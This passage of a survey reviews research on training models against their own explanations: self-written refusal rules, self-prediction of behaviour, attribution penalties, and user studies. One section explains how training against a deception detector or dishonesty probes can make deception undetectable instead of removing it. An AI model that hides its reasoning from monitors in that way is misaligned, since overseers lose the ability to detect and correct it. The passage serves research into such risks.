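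To test the rules, a separate model, Gemini, read each one and wrote one request that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36 percent of the requests that Gemini expected it to refuse. After explanation training, it refused 92 percent and still answered 99 percent of those it was expected to answer. The improvement might have come from sharper rules leading Gemini to write more obviously harmful requests, but the rules also helped on a fixed set of 400 borderline requests. There, Gemini made 81 percent fewer prediction errors with the trained model's rules than with no rules, whereas the untrained model's rules had made its predictions slightly worse.

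Behaviour training made the model safer. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent, a larger increase than the paper's phrase "small shift" suggests. Behaviour training helped an outside reader less. The model refused only 62 percent of the requests that Gemini predicted it would refuse, and on the 400 borderline requests Gemini predicted less accurately with the model's rules than without them. The rules were still vague, so the jury and Gemini could apply them differently. Training both sides equally gave results in between, with a HarmBench rate of 3.5 percent and rules that eliminated 66 percent of Gemini's errors.

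### Regularising behaviour toward a readable rule

Suppose the pneumonia model could write its own rules, and it wrote that asthma raises a patient's risk but predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Explanation training would change the rule to say that asthma lowers the risk, which would be faithful but would not help a patient with asthma. Behaviour training would keep the rule and change the predictions to match it.

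The behaviour direction is a form of regularisation, because it favours some behaviours over others for a reason besides their accuracy. In the general objective from the first section, the written rule serves as the desired explanation $E$, and the jury measures how far the behaviour is from it. Pres and colleagues also keep training on ordinary instructions, which fills the role of the task loss. Unlike weight decay, which favours small weights that don't help a user predict what the model will do, behaviour training favours behaviour that matches a sentence the user can read, and reject, before relying on the model.

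However, a stated rule can be too vague to influence the model's behaviour. In early runs, the model often wrote that it follows the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with almost any response. It could also have satisfied the objective by saying it would refuse everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues addressed these problems with a more detailed question about the rule, a penalty for needless refusals, and jurors with conflicting ethical theories, who tend to disagree about a vague rule. The requests also have to test both sides of the rule. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that training had few refusals to compare with its rules.

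It is also unclear how much the written rule contributed. Pres and colleagues trained another model with a judge that scored responses without seeing any rule, and that model's responses matched Gemini's expectations slightly better than those from behaviour training. The judge's general sense of what is harmful may account for most of the effect.

The researchers acknowledge that the method "may regularize behavior to be naturally explainable" and so discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. The model's general knowledge barely declined in their tests, but those tests concerned when to refuse a request, a policy that is unusually easy to state. Because the model writes the rule itself, behaviour training makes it act more as a reader of the rule would predict, but does not bring it closer to the reasons that reader would accept.

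### Labels from experiments on the model

Researchers who plant cues know where to look for the cause of an answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for causes in ordinary conversations instead. Their automated system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and samples up to 30 responses to each. A second model, the investigator, picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find its cause.

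In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by a number called max, rounds down, and adds a number called min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two numbers a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 response in 30 was wrong. The names had apparently led Gemma to treat max as the upper limit.

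The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. Because the labels come from counting responses before and after the edit, they remain valid even if the investigator's theory about the cause is wrong. False claims are not easy to spot, since the investigator considered each of those edits worth testing.

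Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to judge whether claims about their own behaviour were true or false, using about 40,000 claims for each model. They then tested the models on planted cues, which had not been part of the training. After answering a question that contained a cue, each model had to say whether it would have answered differently without it. The table shows approximate accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. Guessing would give 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, judged the same cases from the transcript alone.

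| Model and type of question | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral verdicts | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral verdicts | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Both models improved on both kinds of question, though the larger one gained little on moral verdicts. Both came close to Opus on new claims from CHIVE, including some from artificial conversations unlike the training data. This generalisation is broader than Hase and Potts found, perhaps because the training data cover so many kinds of behaviour.

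The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The training apparently teaches general facts about how a particular model behaves, which a different model can learn equally well from the same data.

Labels like these describe the model as it was before training, and training can change it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels from the original model. They added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the old one's, so that its behaviour drifted only slightly. Where the correct explanations for the old and new models differed, the new model's explanations usually matched its own behaviour, even though every label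 described the old model. They did so 79 percent of the time on exam questions, 82 percent on moral verdicts and 63 percent on refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which kept behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve the model's predictions.

### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

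The true-or-false task has little practical use, because a user who already has an edit in mind can try it. An explanation that names a cause the user had not thought of would be more useful. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write the investigator's full report, which lists the likely causes of a behaviour and the experiments that support them.

Five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, each judged the same kind of claims about edits, first from the transcript alone and then with the model's report. Reports from the untrained models did not help. Reports from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

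The training reports describe specific experiments and their measured results. For a new transcript, the model writes equally specific predictions without running any experiments, and many of them are wrong. Even an unreliable report helps a weak simulator, which is poor at predicting what would change the behaviour. But a strong simulator can already make a good guess from the transcript, and a confident wrong report can lead it to change a correct answer. An explanation's score can therefore depend as much on the simulator as on the explanation, and a developer who tests with a single weak simulator could mistake a misleading explanation for a useful one.

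Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that answers questions about the activity, and one that describes it in words. Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma with and without each tool. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the one that gives descriptions.

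The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. These tools had previously helped researchers find unusual habits they had deliberately trained into models. Such a habit shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is already in the prompt, and the reader needs to know which part of the prompt matters. The result covers only ordinary models, so it does not show how such tools would perform on models trained to have readable parts.

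### Who made the predictions

Most of these studies used a language model in place of a person, much as earlier work used a student network. The table shows what each study used in place of the user.

| Method | What scored the explanations in training | What made the predictions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from 2020 | A T5 language model | A T5 language model |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | Qwen3-235B or a DeepSeek model | The same model as in training |
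| Self-CTRL, coins | A likelihood formula | Nothing; the stated bias was compared with the flips |
| Self-CTRL, refusals | A jury of prompted Llama models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| CHIVE, true-or-false claims | Nothing; the labels were measured | The trained model itself |
| CHIVE, written reports | Nothing; the model imitated the investigator | Five language models |

People made predictions in only three of the studies mentioned here, and all three also used models. Chen and colleagues used online workers for factual questions but GPT-4 for questions about which of two responses people would prefer. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In the 2020 study, three of the researchers performed the T5 simulator's task on 600 examples, none of them from the jointly trained models. Their scores for individual explanations had a correlation of only 0.29 with the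 simulator's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested self-explanations with both human participants and language models.

A language model can also predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. A model that always gave the right label would therefore score 50 percent. On several datasets, language models scored above 70 percent after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the labels, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations did little to improve their accuracy, whether they were highlighted words, concepts or written reasons.

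Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1" stops a simulator from solving the task directly. But the explanation that then scored best only revealed what each name stood for, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing more often on the model's mistakes and using several simulators. The training studies take some precautions. Hase and Potts kept only the freely altered questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator could not succeed just by answering them itself. They also compared the simulator's accuracy with and without the reasoning. Pres and colleagues made a similar comparison for their 400 borderline requests, but not for the rise from 36 to 92 percent.

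## Whether a better explanation means a changed model

Researchers can test a language model's written explanation by altering the question and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. A heat map of highlighted pixels is harder to test this way because it doesn't imply a particular answer for the next image. Many studies of attribution penalties have therefore measured only how well the heat map matches a person's mask. A better match may mean that the network now uses different evidence, or only that its heat map has changed. A few studies have also measured which evidence the network uses, and often the heat map and the evidence did not change together.

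### How a network can keep a forbidden feature

A gradient penalty applies only at the training examples, so a network can be insensitive to a forbidden feature at each of them and still use it in between. Heo and colleagues trained a small network that did this. With Ross and colleagues' digits, the output could stay flat around each of the ten training shades of the grey square and jump between shades. Their 2017 network evidently did not do this, since its test accuracy recovered.

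Real images also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. Training determines how the output responds to the kinds of variation found in the data, but leaves gradients in many other directions almost unconstrained. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that two classifiers can therefore give the same outputs on all realistic data and have very different explanations. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, radically changed the heat maps of standard image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. These researchers set out to mislead, unlike a developer who adds an explanation penalty. But training with the penalty can have a similar effect, because changing only the unconstrained gradients lowers the penalty without raising the task loss.

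### Clothing with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how often this happens. They pasted small grey pictures of ten types of clothing onto colour photographs, at random sizes, angles and positions, and trained networks to name the clothing. Because they had assembled the images, they knew exactly which pixels showed clothing.

Each version of the dataset contained one of three shortcuts. The first was a coloured square in the top left corner, similar to the markers in some medical photographs. The second was the background; for example, most shirts might appear in front of ships. The third was a tint over the whole image, like the difference between images from two hospitals' scanners. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images, but in only 10 percent of the main test images, the rate expected by chance.

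The researchers trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and also used a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They compared four objectives adapted from VisFIS, the method of Ying and colleagues. In the table, $a$ is the attribution map, scaled to sum to 1, and $E$ is the clothing mask.

| Objective | Added term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\text{CrossEntropy}(f(x_e),y)$ | Wrong answers on a copy, $x_e$, that shows only the clothing |
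| Uncertainty | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,f(x_u))$ | Confident answers on a copy, $x_u$, with the clothing covered |
| Invariance | $\sum_{i\notin E}a_i$ | Attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(a,E)$ | Any mismatch between the attribution map and the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the mask to alter the training images, while Invariance and Alignment use it to score the explanation. Alignment is stricter than Invariance because it also penalises a network for relying on only part of the clothing, such as recognising boots by their heels alone. If the clothing covers two pixels and the network relies on only one, the Invariance penalty is zero but the Alignment penalty is $1-1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.29.

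Dembinsky and colleagues measured each network's accuracy when the shortcut was random. To find out whether the network relied more on the clothing or the shortcut, they subtracted its accuracy on images showing only the shortcut from its accuracy on images showing only the clothing. They measured plausibility mainly as the share of attribution that fell on the clothing, using six explanation methods.

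For faithfulness, they replaced pixels in steps, once from the most to the least important according to the explanation and once in the reverse order. The score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is still the same after the $i$ most important groups of pixels have gone, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the least important groups. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. With 20 steps, the first difference counts in full and the tenth counts only 0.17.

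Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It helped most with the coloured squares and with backgrounds that nearly always matched the clothing, and in those cases the networks usually relied more on the clothing too. Invariance and Alignment raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6. Even 1.6 may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the same shifted images. Uncertainty rarely helped. It could make networks worse at using the shortcut, but it often made them worse at using the clothing as well. The transformer started out more accurate and had less room to improve, but the researchers drew the same conclusions from it.

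The plausibility gains also depended on the explanation method. Invariance and Alignment penalized the plain input gradient during training, and the closely related methods SmoothGrad and integrated gradients showed similar gains. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, showed smaller and less consistent gains. If the networks had switched to using the clothing, these methods should have detected that too.

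### Why tints and faithfulness were difficult

None of the objectives reliably corrected a reliance on the tint, because the tint also covers the clothing. A copy that shows only the clothing is still tinted, so a network can classify it by colour. An attribution penalty has the same weakness because it lets the network use any information inside the mask, including colour. Rieger and colleagues had the same problem with coloured digits and needed a penalty that distinguished colour from shape instead of one region from another.

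The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. When the backgrounds matched the clothing 95 percent of the time, training on Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. When squares matched the clothing 95 percent of the time, training on all four objectives together improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the explanations toward the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

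Part of the fall may come from how the score is calculated. If a network relies on a small square, an explanation that highlights the square is faithful, and the prediction changes as soon as the square is removed. Clothing covers many more pixels, so the prediction of a network that has learned to use it may stay the same for several steps, even if the explanation ranks every pixel correctly, and the score gives those early steps the most weight. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanation has become less accurate, and a network that relies entirely on a shortcut can still score high.

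### Accurate networks with poor heat maps

Viviano and colleagues had already found a mismatch between accuracy and heat maps in chest X-rays. Besides the enlarged-heart task, they trained networks to detect pneumonia. In the training data, 90% of the images with pneumonia showed the patient from one direction. The test data reversed this, so a network that had learned the direction instead of the disease would do worse than guessing.

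They compared several ways of using a mask. One shuffles the pixels outside it. ActDiff, their own method, shows the network the original and shuffled images and penalizes the difference in its internal activity. An adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the two kinds of activity, and trains the first to prevent this. GradMask, like the 2017 penalty, penalizes gradients outside the mask, but it uses the gradients of the difference between the two classes' logits. This avoids the factor that vanishes when the probabilities are equal.

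They scored each heat map by selecting as many of its strongest pixels as there were pixels in the mask. They then divided the area these pixels shared with the mask by the total area the two covered. The table gives average results on test data in which the misleading pattern was reversed. An accuracy of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the model ranked patients perfectly.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: accuracy | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
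|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On enlarged hearts, the most accurate networks were trained on shuffled images, and their heat maps were no better than those of ordinary networks. On pneumonia, GradMask produced the best heat maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. A developer choosing by heat maps would still have picked GradMask over ActDiff, although the heat-map overlaps for pneumonia are all low, so small differences between them mean little.

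A network can highlight the wrong region without having learned a shortcut there. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned from the lungs may also respond to a similar shape in the shoulder. Viviano and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason that networks trained on shuffled images still had attributions outside the mask. A network can also highlight the right region while relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut may lie inside the mask, as the tint did.

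The same researchers also built an artificial task, counting crosses in an image with a misleading box in one corner. Better heat maps went with better accuracy on this task, and the link disappeared only on the X-rays. They caution that their medical datasets were small and the shifts between training and testing extreme.

### When plausible explanations go with right answers

Ying and colleagues found that when an explanation is highly faithful, its plausibility, or how closely it matches a human explanation, helps predict whether the answer is right. They examined four million answers to questions about computer-generated scenes. With highly faithful explanations, the network was right about 90 percent of the time when the match was as close as possible, and about 12.5 percent of the time when it was as poor as possible. With unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship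 with accuracy. As the researchers acknowledge, this pattern doesn't establish that better reasons caused better answers. Easy questions might produce both right answers and plausible explanations.

When averaged over whole networks, plausibility predicted accuracy much less well, with a correlation of only 0.14 and a margin of error of 0.19. The most accurate network on shifted questions, trained with all four VisFIS objectives, had a lower average plausibility than one trained with none of them (0.23 compared with 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match). This fits the clothing and X-ray results.

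The findings differ on whether attribution penalties improve accuracy. On the shifted questions, Alignment alone raised accuracy from 36.8 to 41.6 percent, slightly more than Sufficiency, which reached 40.9 percent. Combining all four objectives raised it further. In the clothing experiment, Alignment had little effect, and adding the other objectives to Sufficiency did not reliably help.

The tasks differ in ways that may explain this. Ying and colleagues' networks receive a list of detected objects, so an attribution refers to a whole object rather than to thousands of pixels. Their shift also changes which answers are common for each type of question, so the main shortcut is the wording of the question. Making a network rely on the right object counteracts that shortcut directly. In the clothing images, both kinds of evidence are in the picture, often in the same pixels.

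Ying and colleagues' Sufficiency result also needs qualifying. Training on copies with randomly chosen objects removed requires no human marks, yet it raised accuracy to 39.1 percent, more than half of the gain. But their random-target control shows that the full method needs real human targets.

### Changing the evidence can lower accuracy

In Ferreira and colleagues' movie-review classifier, the match with human highlights rose sharply for top-layer attention but not for a method that covers all the layers. They measured each layer and found that only the top one had changed. By the top layer, the representation of each word already contains information about the rest of the text, so attention to a highlighted word can still bring in evidence from words that nobody highlighted.

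The classifier nevertheless did better on longer reviews from another dataset, averaging an F1 score of 93.1, compared with 91.0 for ordinary training. Part of the gain came from fewer bad training runs. This looks more like a general stabilising effect than a result of learning better reasons.

Ferreira and colleagues then required the explanations to match:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

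They set the limit $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss a network could reach when trained only on that loss. With top-layer attention, even this barely affected most of the other attribution methods. When they used attention rollout, which combines attention from every layer, the match rose for all the methods they checked. For one method not used in the training loss, it rose from 58 to 81 out of 100.

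The network now relied more on the highlighted words, but its F1 score fell by roughly 1.5 to 3 points on all five test sets, four of which came from other sources. A penalty on gradients multiplied by the input also changed the evidence the network used, but it reduced accuracy more, lowering the F1 score on the longer reviews to 76. The training highlights came from a heuristic, so flaws in them may be partly responsible. Another reason may be that highlights often omit what a classifier needs, as Carton and colleagues found.

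The explanation penalty can therefore fail in opposite ways. A penalty on one layer left the evidence the network used mostly unchanged, while a strict penalty on the whole network made it use evidence that was worse for the task. Sufficiency avoids part of this problem because the network sees the full image as well as the masked copy, and the loss doesn't limit which parts of the full image it uses.

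### Should anyone train on interpretability signals?

Some AI safety researchers object to any training on explanations. Suppose a developer has a tool that detects deceptive reasoning inside a model, and adds its reading to the loss. Training can lower the reading by making the model less deceptive or by making its deception harder to detect, and the developer may no longer have a tool for telling which happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique" and recommends training only on a model's final output.

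Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that doing this to language models in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he argues that the human brain does something similar without defeating itself. A person can feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs, which are part of its learned model of the world.

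In his account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change to predict the world better, and desires change in response to reward. A detector that reads beliefs can affect the reward, and through it the desires, but the reward does not directly rewrite the beliefs. Training therefore does not push the beliefs into a form the detector cannot read. A language model lacks this protection because the same weights hold both.

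Byrnes later added a correction. If the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the detector, reward would not create the undetected one, but it would make the system more likely to repeat that plan if it happened to try it. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language model against a detector. One commenter proposed letting reward update only the weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist.

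The text-classifier results support the objection. Top-layer attention became a worse guide to the network's evidence once training had optimised it, and it took an outside method to reveal this. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Sufficiency fits Byrnes's argument in one respect, because no explanation enters the loss, so training does not directly reward distorting one. But none of these networks separates beliefs from desires, so they cannot test his proposal itself.

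Other evidence counts against a complete ban. The penalty on attention rollout changed attributions that were not in the loss, so training on an explanation can change what a network uses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this more closely, using small classifiers called probes that detect a property such as dishonesty from a model's internal activity. With fixed probes, the unwanted behaviour continued but the probes soon stopped detecting it. Updating the probes as the model changed made harmful and dishonest responses less common, and newly trained probes could still detect both properties about as well as in the original model.

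Here the loss acted directly on the activity that the probes measured, so success did not require the separation Byrnes describes. Updating the detector was enough, at least for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and for properties with plenty of labelled examples. A more capable model might represent deception in a way that those examples do not cover, and the probe could then miss it. Neel Nanda's position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) fits this evidence. He is unsure whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research needed to find out.

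### Checks that tell the two apart

The most direct check is to test the model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each group of cases, because an average or a single group's result can mislead. When Heo and colleagues applied the 2017 gradient penalty to photographs of skin lesions, accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch rose from 56 to 67 percent. Accuracy on benign lesions with a patch also rose, from 97 to 99 percent, while accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 80 to 63 percent. All three changes would also occur if the network had simply become more likely to call any lesion benign, so the improvement on lesions without a patch doesn't establish that the network relied less on the patch.

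Masked inputs can help explain a change in accuracy. If the model now relies on the intended evidence, it should do better when given only that evidence and worse when given only the shortcut. The mask must not reveal the answer by its shape, so Dembinsky and colleagues covered the clothing with a circle instead of cutting out its outline. Masked inputs do not replace shifted data, though. Across Ying and colleagues' networks, accuracy on ordinary test questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted ones, and adding scores from masked inputs changed the correlation to 0.85.

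Attribution methods left out of the training loss are most informative about whether the model changed if they work differently from the method in the loss and cover the whole network. In the clothing experiment, the attribution penalties would have looked more successful under SmoothGrad than they did under LIME, because SmoothGrad is very similar to the gradient that was penalized. If very different methods all show the change, the model probably uses different evidence than before, but it may still have become less accurate, as the movie-review classifier did.

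A hospital could run two of these checks on the pneumonia model with its existing records. It could change a patient's asthma entry, along with related entries such as wheezing, and see whether the predicted risk changes. It could also compare several explanation methods. Shifted data would be much harder to obtain, because they would have to include asthmatics who had pneumonia but did not receive intensive care.

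## Whether people understand the resulting models better

Checking the pneumonia model's outputs can show whether asthma still lowers the predicted risk, but not whether the physician using the model knows this. Very few researchers have tested whether training a model on its explanations helps people understand it. Most studies with people compare ways of explaining a model trained in the usual way, and many measure only which explanation people like.

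### What each kind of evidence can show

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025), 117 people used five-point scales to rate explanations from four language models that the researchers had trained in different ways. One scale measured satisfaction, the extent to which people feel they understand the system well enough, but that feeling can be mistaken. Asking people to choose between two explanations avoids the problem of some people rating everything highly, but it still measures which explanation they like.

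Asking people to predict a model's outputs tests their understanding more directly than measuring the decisions they make with its help. Finding the model's errors is harder than predicting its outputs, because people have to know both what the model does and what it should do. Better decisions matter most to a hospital, but they are ambiguous evidence of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found three earlier studies that deliberately varied whether explanations were correct. All three measured how accurate people and the AI were together, so wrong explanations could have done harm by changing people's trust in the AI rather than their understanding of it.

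| Evidence | What it can show | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether people find an explanation clear or convincing | Fluent writing |
| Preferences | Which of two explanations people find better | A match with what they already believe |
| Predicting the model | Whether people know what the model will do | Giving the right answer when the model is usually right |
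| Finding errors | Whether people know where the model fails | Rejecting more of its outputs in general |
| Better decisions | Whether the model is useful to people | Relying more on a model that is usually right |

Response times, as in Lage and colleagues' quiz, show only how easy an explanation is to follow.

### Changing a house to raise its predicted price

Plumb and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have had people do a task with both a network trained on an explanation penalty and an ordinary one. They recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each of them, five times, to raise a predicted house price into a target range.

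The screen showed two panels in random order, one for a network trained with ExpO and one for an ordinary network. Both started from the same house. Each panel listed the house's features with LIME's estimate of how much changing each one would move the price. Participants picked a feature, raised or lowered its effect on the price, saw the new prediction, and repeated this until they reached the target.

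Some people made as many as 400 changes, which the researchers attributed to bots or random clicking, so they excluded six participants. The other 54 needed an average of 8.00 changes with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference.

| Question | ExpO network | Ordinary network | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which was more useful for the task? | 28 | 11 | 15 |
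| Which better matched your expectations of how the price would change? | 26 | 11 | 17 |

The panels hid the names of the features, so participants could not use what they knew about houses and based their expectations on LIME's estimates. The study therefore tested whether the explanations predicted the network's behaviour, not whether that behaviour matched people's beliefs about property. Some participants preferred the ordinary network because they reached the target quickly with it, perhaps because its price sometimes happened to jump into the range.

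An earlier version of the paper also reported that participants using the ordinary network's explanations did worse than a program that chose features at random. The explanations may have misled them, or the participants may have kept repeating changes that looked promising, as a program that always takes the best-looking step can.

Plumb and colleagues also tested a program that chose its changes using only LIME's estimates. The task was easier for the program with the ExpO network too, so the advantage doesn't require a person to form any idea of how the network works. Participants also did not get noticeably faster over the five rounds. The study shows that ExpO made explanations more reliable to act on, which is useful in itself, but not that people learned anything lasting about the network.

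People may also have needed fewer changes with the ExpO network simply because each change moved the price further. In five published examples of explanations for this dataset, the largest estimated effect of any feature ranged from 0.43 to 0.47 with ExpO and from 0.31 to 0.36 without it. Reporting the smallest number of changes needed to reach the target with each network would have helped rule this out.

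### Judging highlighted sentences

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two networks on the 1,800 movie reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. One network learned from people's highlights which sentences to give weight to, and it classified 90.0 percent of 200 test reviews correctly. The other learned its weights from the verdicts alone and classified 88.5 percent correctly.

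Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw two copies of a review, each with three sentences highlighted by a different network, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the verdict. They preferred the network trained on human highlights for 72 of 166 reviews, preferred the ordinary network for 34, and judged the two equal for 60. The ordinary network tended to pick sentences about the plot, while the one trained on human highlights picked more of the reviewer's opinions.

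This is good evidence that the training made explanations more plausible, since the networks were otherwise almost identical. However, the workers already knew the verdict, so the study could not test whether the highlights helped anyone predict it. The study also used only reviews that both networks had classified correctly, 166 in all.

Strout and colleagues noticed that, on the few reviews both networks got wrong, the network trained on highlights chose sentences supporting its wrong verdict, while the ordinary network chose more sentences supporting the right one. The sentences supporting the wrong verdict may well be the more faithful explanation, but a reader who sees only them has less reason to doubt it. Strout and colleagues consider the sample too small for a conclusion.

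Other kinds of specially trained model have been tested even less with people. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby et al. (2025) found no earlier study showing that people's corrections to a concept bottleneck model improve the joint results of person and model, or that people understand these models better than ordinary networks.

### Predicting ordinary models

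Studies of ordinary models suggest how much to expect from better explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 students. Each student studied 16 examples with a model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new examples. The student then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In another version, students saw an input with its output and predicted the model's output for an altered copy of the input.

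The design prevented several ways of succeeding without understanding the model. The explained examples were separate from the test examples, so an explanation could not give away an answer. The researchers also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so students could not do well by always giving the correct label.

One study tested five kinds of explanation on movie reviews and on census records used to predict income. On the census records, LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 points, with a margin of error of 9. On altered inputs, explanations that compared each case with a similar stored example raised accuracy by about 10 points, also with a margin of 9. No other improvement was statistically significant. Chance alone would be expected to produce one significant result across the 20 overlapping comparisons, so both improvements are uncertain.

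The students' ratings did not predict which explanations helped them work out how the model would respond to altered inputs. An explanation combining four methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve their predictions. Training a model to produce highly rated explanations therefore might not help people understand it better.

Understanding how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants predicted the model's estimates best when it used few features and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked made them worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Penalties that produce small trees or short linear explanations could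 have the same drawback, so tests of these penalties should measure whether people can catch a model's errors as well as predict its outputs.

Explanations can also make people less critical. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when those decisions were wrong. If the AI is usually right, this can still improve people's decisions on average. That is one reason why better decisions are weak evidence that people understand the model.

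*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* mentions datasets on which people understood less well when explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were also more complex. This supports the idea behind ExpO, since if a short explanation describes a network accurately, people don't have to choose between a correct explanation and a simple one. But no one has yet shown that people understand such a network better.

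### When language models explain themselves

People also gain less from language models' explanations than tests with simulators suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
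|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement was about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance, yet people became much more confident. Accuracy rose most, by 6 points, on follow-up questions that included extra facts, and fell by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5.

The participants' comments help explain the mismatch. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but in other cases a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an explanation that persuades people without helping them predict what the model will do.

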